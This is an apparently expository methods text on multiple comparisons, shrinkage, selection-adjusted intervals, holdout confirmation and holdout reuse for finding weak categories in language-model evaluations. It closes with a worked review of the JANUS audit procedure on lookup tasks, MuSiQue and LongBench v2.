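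These probabilities assume that the true accuracies follow a bell curve. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) avoids that assumption by building *confidence sets* for ranks, which are ranges that contain the true rank at least 95% of the time. The paper illustrates the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. The Trenton area ranks third. To find the range for its rank, the paper calculates intervals for the differences between Trenton and each of the other four areas, wide enough to hold for all four at once. One area is clearly better than Trenton, one is clearly worse and two could be either, so the range for Trenton's rank is 2 to 4.

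The same approach can list every area that might belong in the bottom few. The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does both tasks. It needs only the scores, their standard errors, and any correlations between the scores.

The team's list of categories that might be among the worst five includes practically all of them. To drop a category from the list, the team would have to show that at least five others are harder. Holding the error rate to 5% over all pairs of categories requires a gap of about 50 points, and the fifth-lowest score is 56%, so even a perfect score wouldn't be far enough above it. Mogstad and colleagues found the same problem with neighbourhoods. Their ranking of the 50 most populous areas was fairly precise but became much less informative when they included all areas or split them into counties and Census tracts.

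They also warn against resampling the raw data and recording how the ranks change. These bootstrap ranges can miss the true ranks too often when several true values are close together, as the team's probably are.

### Whether a multilevel model replaces correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that shrinkage makes most corrections unnecessary. They recommend a *multilevel model*, which estimates all the categories together along with how much they vary. Corrections like Bonferroni widen the interval around each estimate without moving it, whereas a multilevel model shrinks the estimates toward each other, so fewer differences look convincing.

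Part of their argument is about what counts as an error. A false finding, in the usual sense, requires a category exactly as hard as the average, and they doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero in social research. They worry about getting the direction of a difference wrong and badly misjudging its size. This is fairly persuasive for an evaluator, since no two kinds of problem are likely to be exactly equally hard.

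Shrinkage multiplies the difference between two categories by w and its standard error by √w, so the ratio that determines significance is multiplied by √w. For the team, √0.31 is 0.55, which raises the gap needed for a significant difference between two categories chosen in advance from the earlier 25 points to 46. With a Bonferroni correction for all 780 pairs, the gap would have to be 52 points. In this table, the model is therefore nearly as strict as the correction, although it doesn't take into account how many comparisons the team makes.

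When the true differences are large compared with the noise, w is close to 1 and the multilevel model hardly changes the scores, whereas Bonferroni gets stricter with each added comparison however large those differences are. Gelman and colleagues compared US states on a fourth-grade mathematics test, where the differences are large, and the multilevel model separated more pairs of states than a correction for the false discovery rate did.

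They also ran a simulation based on an old study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, small next to the standard errors of 9 to 18. In each of 1,000 simulated studies, they compared every pair of schools. The ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and the multilevel model did in 5%. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right direction under the ordinary analysis and 89% under the multilevel model. But the simulation drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the model assumes, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs when that assumption fails.

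Shrinkage can fail when the categories aren't comparable. It treats them as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the scores, nobody had reason to expect any one of them to be harder. If five of the team's categories were in a language the tested model had barely seen, pulling their scores toward those of the other 35 would make them look better than they are. Gelman and colleagues accept this and say that such knowledge belongs in the statistical model. The regression version of shrinkage is one way to include it. They also concede that with many kinds of outcome and subgroup at once, building a suitable model is hard and needs more research.

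An isolated severe failure is harder to handle, because the team may have no warning of it. Suppose that 39 categories have a true accuracy of 71% and one has 31%. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 6 points, which match the team's estimates. The bad category would typically get about 8 of its 25 items right, or 32%. Shrinkage would raise that to 58%, with an interval from 48% to 68%. The report would still show the category as harder than average, but by 12 points instead of the true 39. Bonferroni, which flags categories with 9 or fewer items right, would catch this one more than three times in four and would not change its raw score.

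A different prior can reduce the damage. In some of their models, Wolbers and colleagues used a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls small differences strongly toward zero but lets a few large ones stay large. In the scenario with one failing subgroup, models with this prior identified that subgroup slightly more often than models with a bell-curve prior (65% against 62%). The horseshoe prior is only a partial solution, because its intervals contained the true value for that subgroup only 73% to 81% of the time.

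Gelman and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the team is dividing a training budget, because the team then wants good estimates for all 40 categories, and moderate errors in either direction do about equal harm. If one hidden failure could hurt users, the team should also look at the raw scores and test each category against a fixed threshold.

### Intervals for a category chosen as the lowest

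Shrinkage gives narrow intervals because it makes an assumption about the other categories. Some methods give a valid interval for a selected category without that assumption. The simplest is to use intervals that hold for all 40 categories at once, since they also hold for whichever category ranks last. With a Bonferroni correction, the margin is about 30 points on either side of the score.

That is often wider than necessary, because a category that scored far above the rest was never going to come last. The *zoom correction* of Zrnic and Fithian spends nearly all of the permitted error on the categories that could plausibly have been selected. They describe it for the highest score, but it works the same way for the lowest:

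1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin r for all the categories.
2. Take the category furthest from the selected one. If the gap between their scores is more than 4r, drop it and subtract a tiny amount from the 5% error allowance.
3. Recalculate r for the categories that remain, and go on to the next furthest.
4. Stop when a gap is 4r or less, and use the current r as the margin on the side facing the other categories.

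The margin on the other side uses 2r instead of 4r, so it can be narrower. This makes sense because the lowest score is more likely to be too low than too high.

A hypothetical larger test has 1,000 items in each of 40 categories. The lowest score is 50%, five others are within 5 points of it, and the remaining 34 are at 72% or above. The Bonferroni margin is 4.7 points, so the correction excludes any category more than 19 points above the lowest. This removes all 34 high-scoring categories, and correcting for only the remaining six reduces the margin to 3.8 points. If a single category were far below all the others, its interval would be almost the same as an uncorrected one.

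The zoom correction changes nothing for the team's test. It requires a gap of four times 30 points, or 120, and no two accuracies can differ by that much. Even the 2r rule needs a gap of 59 points, and a perfect score is only 52 points above the lowest. The method helps when the categories are large or their accuracies differ widely. Zrnic and Fithian also use it to list which candidates could truly be the best. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from language models, it cut the list of models that might have the highest win rate from nine to six.

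The 95% guarantee of these methods averages over every category that might have come last. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be the wrong guarantee. A team that publishes a claim about contract law because it came last would want the interval to be right in 95% of the tests in which contract law comes last. A method can meet the average guarantee and still do badly for a category that comes last only when it is very unlucky. In one of the paper's simulations, the zoom correction reached its stated coverage on average but fell short of it when a particular winner was selected.

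Earlier methods with the stronger guarantee often gave uselessly wide intervals when several candidates were close. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this by adding a little randomness to the choice. The team would draw a category at random, with probabilities that fall steeply as the score rises, instead of always taking the lowest score. If it accepts a category that is on average at most half a standard deviation, or 5.5 points, above the lowest, each of the two categories with 12 right would have about a 47% chance of selection. Each category with 13 right would be about 15 times less likely to be selected than either of those two.

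The random draw makes the selection easy to correct for. Because the team set the probabilities itself, it knows how likely this category was to be chosen at any score it might have had. It can then calculate the score's distribution given that the category was chosen, and find the true accuracies that fit the observed score. The calculation also gives a single corrected estimate, without assuming that the categories are similar.

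In the same simulation, these intervals were shorter than those from the zoom correction. An older conditional method gave intervals almost six times as long. Using half the data to pick the winner and the other half to measure it produced intervals closer in length but picked worse candidates. For right-or-wrong answers, though, the new method's guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples, and 25 items per category is a small sample.

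## Confirming weak categories on new items

Testing the model on new items of the same kind can settle whether the last-place category is really weak. Corrections, shrinkage and selection-adjusted intervals can't, because they all use the 1,000 marks the team already has. The model should do better on a fresh sample if bad luck caused much of the 48%, and badly again if the category is hard.

### Discovery and holdout

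The *discovery set* is the group of items that an evaluator uses to propose or select candidates. The *holdout set* is a separate group that plays no part in the selection and serves only to check the selected candidates. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the category definitions, in enough detail that someone who hasn't seen the model's answers could sort new items into them.
2. Select candidates on the discovery set, by any method.
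3. Write down the candidates, the comparison standard, the test, the correction and the smallest deficit that would change a decision.
4. Run the model on the holdout set once, and report the result for every candidate.

Step 1 also covers numerical cut-offs. In their audits of public benchmarks, Repantis and colleagues counted a question as long if it had more words than the median discovery question. They set that cut-off without looking at any errors and applied it unchanged to the holdout.

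The test in step 3 can be a significance test or a minimum gap. Repantis and colleagues require a gap of at least 10 points on the holdout, in the same direction as before. A minimum gap is easy to explain, but a category whose true gap is exactly 10 points will pass only about half the time, no matter how many items it has. A significance test becomes more likely to detect that category as the team adds items.

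### Correcting only for the candidates carried forward

Suppose the team carries forward the two categories with 12 right answers and one of the two with 13. It breaks the tie by choosing the kind of request users send more often, a criterion that doesn't depend on the scores.

The team picked these three categories from 40 without using the holdout items, so an ordinary category's p-value on the holdout will be 5% or less at most 5% of the time, however unlucky the category was on the discovery set. Only three tests can now produce a false finding, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/3 = 1.7%, compared with 0.125% for all 40 categories.

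Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, prove that this kind of procedure controls the familywise error rate, and show that Holm's method works on the selected candidates. The proof requires each ordinary candidate's test result to be independent of all the scores that guided the selection. A team can break this condition by accident if it puts two questions about the same passage on opposite sides of a split, because their scores are still linked. The team should therefore keep whole passages together. New items that closely copy the questions the model got wrong cause the same problem.

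A holdout doesn't remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out. If the team tested all 40 categories on two separate sets of items and reported any with a p-value of 5% or less on both, each ordinary category would have up to a 0.25% chance of passing. The chance of at least one false finding could still reach 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or almost 10%.

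### Splitting the items or adding new ones

The team has already ranked its categories on all 1,000 marks, so none of those items can serve as a holdout. It could have split the items before looking at the marks, but with 25 items per category, each half would have had only 12 or 13 from each.

With three candidates and 12 holdout items each, a candidate passes only if the model gets 4 or fewer items right. A category with a true accuracy of 50% would pass 19% of the time. It would also have to be among the three lowest on the 13 discovery items, which would happen about half the time if the other 39 categories were at 70%. The chance of confirming this 20-point deficit is therefore about 10%. A Bonferroni-corrected test of all 40 categories, using all 25 items in each, would have an 11% chance of detecting it.

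Guo and Romano reach a similar conclusion in an idealised setting with very many hypotheses, where even the best split only matches Bonferroni. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* gives an example in which a test on all the data has power 0.99. On half the data its power falls to 0.87, and the chance of passing on both halves is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76.

Guo and Romano's own method uses all the data for both selection and testing instead of splitting it. It selects candidates by the sum of their squared measurements and tests them with a t-statistic, and these two quantities are independent when the true average is zero. The method doesn't suit right-or-wrong marks, because both quantities then depend only on the number of right answers and so aren't independent.

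New items work much better because the team can write them only for the three candidates. It can choose those candidates using all 25 original items, which puts the category with 50% accuracy among the lowest three about 71% of the time. If that category is chosen, a test with 200 new items per candidate would almost certainly confirm the deficit. The overall chance of confirming it rises from about 10% to about 71%, but this requires writing 600 items.

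A split still makes sense when categories have hundreds of items each or when new items are very expensive. It also has the advantage that the two halves come from the same source and differ in difficulty only by chance.

### Matching the difficulty of new items

New items that are easier than the originals can hide a real weakness, and harder ones can make an ordinary category look weak.

The shift can be larger than the deficit the team is looking for. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set, and attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

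Items written by a language model, by contrast, tend to be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests and kept only questions that passed human checks. On the negation test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% with the human-written questions and 84% with the generated ones. Most of the other models they tested also scored higher on the generated versions. Researchers who compared the two kinds of question often preferred the generated ones, so a quality review wouldn't have revealed that they were easier.

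Asking a language model to judge difficulty is unlikely to solve this. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' ratings with measured difficulty on a large reading and writing test. All the models had trouble identifying hard items, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care than most. They wanted new problems that matched GSM8k, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Human writers saw three examples and had to produce a problem with a given number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too, and made three checks:

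- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- People solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models released before GSM8k, which couldn't have memorised it, scored about the same on both sets.

Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 reached the final set. At that rate, the team would need about 1,050 drafts to get 600 usable items.

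The team can also check how hard the new items are by including control items from the categories it didn't select. The same writers produce them under the same instructions, preferably without knowing which categories might be weak. In the other 37 categories, the model got 663 of the 925 original items right, or 72%. If it gets about 72% of the control items right, the new items are probably about as hard as the old ones. If it gets 80%, the new items are probably easier, and 70% is no longer a fair standard for the candidates.

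With 200 control items, this check has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it can miss a moderate shift. The team could instead compare each candidate directly with the control items, which cancels any shift that affects both equally. That comparison needs more data because the control score is also noisy. With a single candidate, detecting a 10-point deficit takes about 280 items in each group, compared with 136 when the standard is fixed at 70%.

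### How many new items to collect

For a one-sided test against a fixed standard, the approximate number of items is:

n = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁))²

p₀ is the comparison accuracy, and p₁ is the true accuracy the team wants to detect. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% test, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The first term limits how often ordinary categories are confirmed as weak, and the second gives a weak category an 80% chance of being confirmed.

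If the team takes the observed 48% at face value, the calculation is:

1. The first term is 1.645 × √0.21 = 0.754.
2. The second is 0.842 × √(0.48 × 0.52) = 0.421.
3. Their sum, divided by the deficit of 0.22, is 5.34, and its square is 28.5, so the team needs 29 items.

The formula treats scores as a bell curve. An exact test needs 33 items because the number of right answers has to be whole.

The shrunken estimate, 63.3% before rounding, implies a deficit of only 6.7 points, so the formula gives a sample size of about 300 items. If the team collected 33 items and the true accuracy was 63%, the test would detect the weakness only about one time in five. The team might then dismiss a real weakness because it had planned for a much larger one.

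Testing three candidates together lowers the cut-off to 1.7% and raises z₁ to 2.128, so each candidate needs about 40% more items.

| True accuracy | Deficit (points) | Items for one candidate | Items for each of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | 49 |
| 60% | 10 | 136 | 193 |
| 63.3% | 6.7 | about 300 | about 420 |

In Python:

```
from math import ceil, sqrt
from scipy.stats import norm

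def items_needed(p0, p1, candidates=1):
    z1 = norm.ppf(1 - 0.05 / candidates)
    z2 = norm.ppf(0.80)
    top = z1 * sqrt(p0 * (1 - p0)) + z2 * sqrt(p1 * (1 - p1))
    return ceil((top / (p0 - p1)) ** 2)

items_needed(0.70, 0.60, candidates=3)    # 193
```

These figures assume independent items. If the new items were grouped by passage and as strongly correlated as those in the earlier five-passage example, the team would need 2.76 times as many, or more than 530 per candidate instead of 193.

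The smallest deficit that would change a decision is a better basis for choosing the sample size than an estimate from the discovery set. If the team would only collect training data for a category at least 10 points below average, 200 new items per candidate are enough. The test may well find nothing. Based on the shrunken estimate and its uncertainty, the last-place category has a little under a 50% chance of passing.

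Miller suggests using the same kind of calculation to decide whether an evaluation is worth running. If the team can afford only 30 new items per candidate, it might do better to put all 90 into one category or spend the money elsewhere.

### How a holdout wears out

Suppose the second candidate just misses being confirmed as weak on its 200 new items. Someone reads the wrong answers, notices that many involve negative numbers, and limits the category to items with negative numbers. The model scores much worse on that subset of the same 200 items, so the narrower category passes the confirmation test.

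The narrower category may be a real weakness, but the holdout hasn't confirmed it, because the idea for it came from the holdout errors. Those 200 items are now part of the discovery set for the new definition. Lowering the required deficit after seeing the result causes the same problem. Each revised definition also adds another comparison.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the error can become. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. Because the labels were random, no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. This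 estimate was biased because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several studies suggesting that reuse does less harm in practice. On the new ImageNet test set, for example, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as on the original, so years of reuse had apparently not favoured the wrong ones. But that evidence concerns whole models on large test sets. A team that keeps redefining categories around a couple of hundred marks can fit noise much more easily.

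### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst consult a holdout many times. The analyst has free access to the discovery set but can reach the holdout only through a program:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of a category's items that the model gets right.
2. The program calculates it on both the discovery set and the holdout set.
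3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the discovery result.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the analyst needs a new holdout.

The analyst learns from most answers only that the discovery result was about right, so there is little to overfit to. The use of noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for answering questions about a dataset without revealing much about any single record. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

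The guarantee requires a great many items. For m questions, a tolerance of τ and a failure probability of β, the number of holdout items is of the order of:

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The first factor is roughly the number of items the analyst would need if all the questions were fixed in advance. The second factor increases that number to allow for choosing questions along the way, and it grows roughly with the square root of B when B is large. For ten questions fixed in advance, about 300 items would put every answer within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability. With the constants in the proof, Thresholdout would need about a million items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their own experiment used much less noise with 10,000 holdout records. Even so, 200 items per category are far too few for this method.

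The team has two simpler options. The first is to write new items for each round. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this the conservative approach in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, because the number of items grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It is practical for two or three rounds.

The second option is to have a colleague keep the holdout results and tell the team only whether each candidate passed. Suppose the team checks one candidate per round for three rounds, and each result can change what it tests next. There are one possible first test, two possible second tests and four possible third tests, so a cut-off of 0.05/7 = 0.7% covers all seven. Each further round roughly doubles the number of possible tests and halves the cut-off, so the team can't continue for long on 200 items. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in another of their methods. *Which Self-Improvements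 Should We Trust?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on one benchmark. Its method, REUSE, releases only the decisions and divides the permitted error among all the possible sequences of decisions.

### Repeated splits of the same items

A team that can't get new items might split the old ones at random many times and count how often a category looks weak in both halves. For the last-place category, with 12 right out of 25, both halves score below 70% in 98% of random splits. The 98% follows entirely from the 12 and the 25, so it adds no evidence that the category is weak. An ordinary category that got 12 of 25 right by bad luck would have the same figure.

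*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) shows this for clinical trials. When researchers search a trial for patients whom the treatment harms, one method admits a subgroup only if both halves show harm in, say, at least 90% of random splits. León and Anderson derive a formula that closely approximates this percentage from the subgroup's estimated effect and its standard error, so researchers don't need to split the data. León and Anderson use it to screen candidates, then separately correct the selected subgroup's effect for the winner's curse.

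Cross-validation, which rotates the data between discovery and checking, has the same limitation. Dwork and colleagues note that neither it nor the bootstrap would have prevented the false 63%. Repeated splits can still show how stable a selection is. If a category drops out of the bottom three whenever two particular items fall in the other half, the team should read those items before spending money on new ones. Repantis and colleagues likewise treat repeated splits as a test of sensitivity, not as independent confirmation.

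### Writing up the result

The report should state how many candidate categories the team examined and how it selected the ones it tested. It should give the number of items and an interval for each score. When items come in groups, Miller recommends also reporting the number of clusters.

The report should include every candidate tested on the holdout, including those that failed. If the team published only the candidates that passed, those candidates' holdout scores would again tend to exaggerate the weakness, though less than before. The holdout scores should exclude the discovery items for a similar reason.

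The report should end with the smallest deficit the test had a good chance of finding, so that readers don't assume an unconfirmed category has no weakness. A report for the running example might read as follows, with hypothetical results on new items:

The team tested the model on 1,000 items, 25 in each of 40 categories defined in advance. Overall accuracy was 70%. The team examined no other groupings, and no category was significantly below 70% after correction for multiple comparisons. It selected the three lowest for a second test: A (12 of 25 right), B (12) and C (13). C had tied with another category, and the team chose it because users send such requests more often. The team then wrote 200 new items for each of the three and ran the model on them once. The model got 116 right in A (58%, interval 50% to 66%), 131 in B (65.5%, interval 57% to 73%) and 142 in C (71%, interval 63% to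 78%). These intervals hold jointly at the 95% level. Only A was significantly below 70% (Holm-adjusted p-value below 0.001). The model scored 71.5% on 200 control items from the other 37 categories, against 72% on their original items, so the new items appear to be about as hard as the old ones. The test had about 80% power to detect a deficit of 10 points, so B and C may have smaller deficits. The team did not retest the other 37 categories individually.

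## A published audit of three sets of candidate categories

An audit by Repantis and colleagues follows these steps in order, from a fixed list of candidates to a check on a holdout set. They built a procedure called JANUS to decide which error patterns to report, and applied it to three small tests. They then ran standard tests on the same data and measured how often JANUS reports false patterns and how often it misses real ones.

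All three audits tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. In *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic describes the model's successor as "a significant step up", so the audits are now more useful for testing the method than for describing current models.

### How JANUS selects and checks candidates

Each candidate in JANUS is a yes-or-no property of the items, such as whether the question is long. A candidate's *lift* is the model's error rate on items with the property minus its error rate on items without it. For the team's last-place category, the error rates are 52% and 29.4%, so the lift is 22.6 points. A negative lift means the model does better on items with the property. JANUS looks for differences in both directions.

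JANUS creates *decoys* to find out how large a lift chance can produce. It picks a candidate at random and shuffles its yes and no labels across the discovery items, leaving the model's errors unchanged. If 20 of 80 items were long, 20 random items now count as long. The decoy is the same size as the real category, but any connection with the errors is accidental.

JANUS then looks for one cut-off to apply to every candidate. For each possible cut-off, it estimates what share of the candidates that reach it are false:

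estimated false discovery proportion = (L/K) × D / max(1, R)

L is the number of candidates and K is the number of decoys. R is the number of candidates whose lift reaches the cut-off in either direction, and D is the number of decoys whose lift does. So (L/K) × D estimates how many candidates would reach the cut-off by chance. The "max" prevents division by zero. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same kind of ratio, but calculates the number expected by chance from p-values.

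Suppose an audit has 10 candidates and 200 decoys, so each decoy counts as a twentieth of a candidate. The table gives made-up results for four cut-offs.

| Cut-off (points) | Candidates reaching it | Decoys reaching it | Expected by chance | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 25 | 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 20 | 7 | 20 | 1.00 | 14% |

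JANUS uses the lowest cut-off with an estimate of 10% or less. Here that is 25 points, so six candidates go on to the holdout set. The estimate can rise and fall as the cut-off changes, which is why a cut-off of 30 points fails even though 25 passes. Early code for the study judged each candidate at its own lift and would have dropped the candidate with a lift of 30 points. When Repantis and colleagues switched to a common cut-off, some simulation results changed but the main findings didn't.

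JANUS confirms a candidate if its lift on the holdout set has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, and if there are enough items with and without the property. This check is fairly lenient. If half of 60 holdout items have a property unrelated to the errors, and the model gets about half the items wrong, the lift will still reach 10 points in the required direction about a quarter of the time.

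### Lookup tasks with a built-in weakness

For the first audit, Repantis and colleagues built 160 tasks and put half in each set. In each task, the model gets a document of linked tables and has to find a project's renewal code. In the short version, one table lists each project's code. In the long version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one long task, the model answered with the vendor's identifier, so it had stopped after the first of three lookups.

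The tasks also varied in four other ways. Some questions gave a staff badge number instead of the project, which added two lookups. Some documents had several people with the same name, some had the needed rows near the end of each table, and some ran each table together into one line. The 10 candidates were these five properties and five combinations of them.

The model got 102 tasks right, or 64%. With 200 decoys, JANUS confirmed six candidates:

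| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, badge number | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, badge number, repeated names | 70% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, repeated names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, run-together tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
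| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are versions of one pattern. Long-chain tasks account for 52 of the 58 errors, so almost any group made up only of such tasks will look bad next to the rest of the test. For example, the model got 23 of the 40 long-chain tasks with run-together tables wrong, but it got 29 of the other 40 long-chain tasks wrong. Run-together tables went with slightly fewer errors, a difference that could be chance, yet JANUS confirmed the combination as a weakness. A team that responded by training the model on run-together tables would be working on the wrong problem. Comparing the combination with the remaining long-chain tasks would test whether the second property adds any difficulty.

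The sixth finding is that the model made fewer errors when the needed rows were near the end. Repantis and colleagues treat this as specific to their experiment. They also caution that a confirmed property may not cause the errors, since in natural data it can be a proxy for something nobody measured.

JANUS repeated the analysis on 200 random splits of the same results. It confirmed the long chain in every split, but confirmed each of the other five candidates in between 132 and 198 of them. A different split could easily have produced a shorter list.

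### Two public benchmarks with no confirmed patterns

The second audit used questions from the benchmark in *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), each of which links two to four simpler questions. The model got 84 of 150 right. The seven candidates included the number of steps, the length of the question and the position of the answer in the text. Repantis and colleagues excluded another property because 141 of the questions had it, leaving only nine for comparison. None of the seven passed the discovery step.

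The third audit used *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a long-document benchmark with 503 four-option multiple-choice questions. Only 115 questions, all from the benchmark's "short" group, met the audit's limits on format and length. The model answered 56 of them correctly (49%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 41 candidate categories ranged from subject area to the density of numbers in the text, and each needed only three items in each half to qualify. Again, none passed the discovery step.

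None of the 48 candidates had a discovery p-value of 5% or less even before correction, so a strict correction doesn't explain these empty results. Chance alone would usually produce one or two p-values that low.

A search program gave a more alarming picture of the same benchmark. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a program that searches combinations of properties and ranks the resulting groups by a score:

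score = α × (group error rate/overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all items/group items − 1)

The first part raises the score of groups with high error rates, the second lowers the score of small groups, and the user sets the balance with α. Because the score depends only on proportions, a group of 10 items in a test of 100 scores the same as a group of 1,000 in a test of 10,000 with the same error rates, although the smaller group is much weaker evidence. SliceLine has no built-in significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because minimum group sizes are typically large and people use statistical tests when they inspect the results. The default minimum is 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

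On LongBench v2, SliceLine's top groups had error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. The group at 93% had shorter documents, questions that overlapped heavily with them, and a low density of named entities.

The strength of the evidence for that group depends on its size, which Repantis and colleagues don't report. Three properties that each divide the questions in half would leave about 14 of the 115. With 41 yes-or-no properties, there are 85,280 ways to define a group by three conditions. If each group had 14 questions, chance alone would produce dozens of groups with 13 or more errors, an error rate of at least 93%. A group of 41 with 38 errors has the same 93% rate, but chance would almost never produce one, even in such a large search. A group of about 14 is plausible, because the top group in the lookup tasks also had three conditions and probably contained only about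 20 tasks.

JANUS didn't test this group. Its 41 candidates were single properties, so its empty result is not evidence against a three-way combination. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that JANUS can't find a failure that isn't on its list. To settle this, an evaluator would have to add the combination to the list and test the model on new questions.

SliceLine's result on MuSiQue is easier to dismiss. One of its top groups, shorter questions whose supporting paragraphs weren't next to each other, had an error rate of 55%, against 44% overall. The second condition holds for 141 of the 150 questions, so the group is nearly the same as the shorter questions alone. Question length didn't pass when JANUS tested it.

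### A 36-point difference that nearly disappeared

In a separate analysis of the LongBench results, Repantis and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time to see what each contributed. They used a simpler rule, under which a candidate passes the *decoy floor* if its lift is larger than 95% of the decoys' lifts. They also split the questions differently and required at least eight items with and without each property. That left 34 candidates:

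1. On the 57 discovery questions, 20 of the 34 had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction.
2. Only one was above the decoy floor of 32 points. Its lift was 36 points.
3. On the 58 holdout questions, its lift was 5 points, so the rule rejected it.

A report based on the first step alone would have listed 20 patterns. But in a sample this small, a property unrelated to the errors has a lift of 10 points or more roughly half the time, so chance would produce about 17 such patterns from 34 candidates. The decoy floor lets through about 5% of unrelated candidates, which is one or two of the 34. Only one candidate passed, which is no more than chance would produce, and its fall from 36 points to 5 looks like the winner's curse.

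Measured lift shrinks for real patterns too. In the lookup tasks, all six candidates that passed the same kind of floor held up, but their average lift fell from 46 points to 34. A small holdout lift also doesn't prove that a pattern is false. With 58 questions, the standard error of a lift is at least 13 points, so the LongBench candidate could still have a true lift of 20 points.

### JANUS compared with standard tests

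Repantis and colleagues also replaced the decoys with standard tests, which shuffle the errors instead of the property labels. They kept the candidates, splits and holdout rule the same. The table shows how many of the 10 lookup candidates each method selected. All the selected candidates then passed the holdout check.

| Discovery method | Candidates selected |
|---|---|
| p-value of 5% or less, no correction | 4 |
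| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% target | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% target | 6 |
| Max-T, 5% level | 3 |
| JANUS's ratio with shuffled errors in place of decoys, 10% target | 6 |
| JANUS, 10% target | 6 |

None of the methods selected any candidates on the two public benchmarks. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% target selected more candidates than the uncorrected test because its cut-off for the sixth-smallest of 10 p-values is 6%, compared with 5% for the uncorrected test. Two of the six candidates it selected must have had discovery p-values between 5% and 6%.

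JANUS therefore found nothing that Benjamini-Hochberg missed at the same target, and Repantis and colleagues say that the decoys showed no advantage here. JANUS did worse than Benjamini-Hochberg when there was nothing to find. The researchers tested this by shuffling the errors within the discovery and holdout sets 50,000 times, so that any finding would be false. The table gives the share of runs with at least one false finding, using a 10% target for both methods.

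| Audit | Benjamini-Hochberg, selected | Benjamini-Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, selected | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tasks | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

When no pattern is real, a method that keeps the false discovery rate to 10% should select something in at most 10% of runs. On LongBench v2, JANUS did so in 23%, largely because it used only 100 decoys for 41 candidates. Suppose a candidate has a lift that decoys reach 1% of the time. On average, 0.41 of the 41 candidates would have a lift that large by chance, so if only this one does, the estimated false discovery rate should be 41% and the candidate should fail. But 37% of the time, none of the 100 decoys reaches that lift, so the estimate is zero and the candidate passes. With 1,000 decoys, it would pass only if two or fewer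 reached that lift, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

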